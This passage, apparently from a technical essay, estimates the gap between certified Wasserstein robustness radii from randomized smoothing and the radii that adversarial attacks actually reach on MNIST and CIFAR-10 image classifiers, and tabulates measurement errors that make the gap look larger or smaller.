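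Even Levine and Feizi don't give both certified and attacked accuracy at any non-zero radius within the certificate's range. They reused the attack settings of Wong and colleagues, which start at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and multiply it by 1.1 every 10 iterations, up to 200 iterations, reaching about 1.83. No certificate at σ = 0.01 can exceed 0.020, so certified accuracy is already zero at the smallest radius they attacked. Since 0.3 is 23 times the median certificate, the ratio of the median attack radius to the median certificate couldn't have been below 23, however strong the attack.

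The gap looks smaller when measured by the share of undecided images. At radius 0.0132, the certificate covers half the test images, and the classifier gets 98.0% right without an attack, so at most 48% are undecided. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation at the median certified radius of 0.000223 gives at most 28%. Levine and Feizi ran the CIFAR-10 attack on a random sample of 1,000 images, starting at radius 0.001, about 4.5 times the median certified radius.

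Nobody appears to have run a stronger attack on the smoothed classifier, but results on other networks allow an estimate of its effect. On an ordinary MNIST network, the attack by Hu and colleagues lowered the average breaking radius from 0.443 to 0.135, a factor of about 3.3. If the same factor held for the smoothed model, a gap of about 30 would remain. The other rows in the table apply the corrections to the certificate in turn.

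| Correction | Divides the gap by | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 100 |
| Stronger attack, borrowed from the ordinary network | 3.3 | about 30 |
| Better smoothing bound, same votes | 1.7 | about 17 |
| City-block cost for both | 1 to 1.4 | 12 to 17 |
| Unlimited samples | 1.05 | 12 to 17 |

The city-block row gives a range because Levine and Feizi divided their radii by √2 to allow for diagonal moves. Without that division, the certified radius is about 1.4 times as large, but an adversarial image is also farther from the original if its intensity moved diagonally.

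The factor of 3.3 is the weakest part of the estimate. It is close to the factor of 3.5 for an ordinary MNIST network in the results of Wu and colleagues, where interpolating between their radii gives a median breaking radius of about 0.45 under projected Sinkhorn and 0.13 under exact projection. But the factor can be much larger for a defended network. On the MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn, that attack left 71% of images correctly classified even at radius 1.28, while the attack by Hu and colleagues cut accuracy to 50% at about 0.10. That is a factor of at least 12, which would reduce the hundredfold gap to 8 or less before any correction to the certificate. This network had probably overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, and the smoothed classifier never trained on it, so 12 is likely too high for smoothing. The hundredfold figure is also rough, since Levine and Feizi describe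 the gap only as "two orders of magnitude".

Testing the estimate directly with the original procedure can take two million runs of the network for one image, because it uses a full vote at each of 200 iterations. The image's certificate takes 11,000 runs. An attacker could reduce the computation by using a much smaller vote during the search and taking the full vote only on promising images. Confirming each success with fresh noise would also remove successes that were due to chance.

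### Errors that distort the gap

| Error | Effect on the gap | How it shows in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping pixels after projection | looks smaller | the code clips the final image, or its total intensity has changed |
| Small transport window in the attack | looks larger | accuracy levels off above zero as the radius grows |
| Small transport window in the certificate | looks smaller, and the proof doesn't cover the ball | the maximum in the dual runs only over nearby pixels |
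| City-block certificate beside a Euclidean attack | looks smaller, by up to 1.4 times | the ground costs differ, or the paper doesn't state them |
| Nominal attack radius in place of the distance | looks larger | the paper gives no exact distances |
| Attacked accuracy called robustness | disappears from view | "robust accuracy" appears with an attack but no verifier |

Hu and colleagues list Levine and Feizi among those who clamp, but clamping probably had little effect on Levine and Feizi's measurement because the projected Sinkhorn attack is so weak.

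Wong and colleagues tested several window sizes. With a 3 × 3 window, their attack reduced accuracy to no lower than 2.8% on an ordinary MNIST network and 41% on a network with certified ℓ∞ robustness. The larger windows they tried all performed about equally well. In a 3 × 3 window, each unit of intensity can move at most √2 pixels, so increasing the radius beyond about 1.41 doesn't help the attacker. For a 5 × 5 window, the corresponding limit is 2.83, well above the radii in these experiments.

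Mixed ground costs can also affect a comparison between two attacks. Wegel and colleagues measured their attack in city-block distance. If they took projected Sinkhorn's radii in Euclidean units, the difference in units alone could explain why their perturbations were 1.2 times as large.

Levine and Feizi call their attacked accuracy results "a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack" because their way of counting successes favours the attacker. That is correct for the particular attack they ran, but the results are not a lower bound on robust accuracy.
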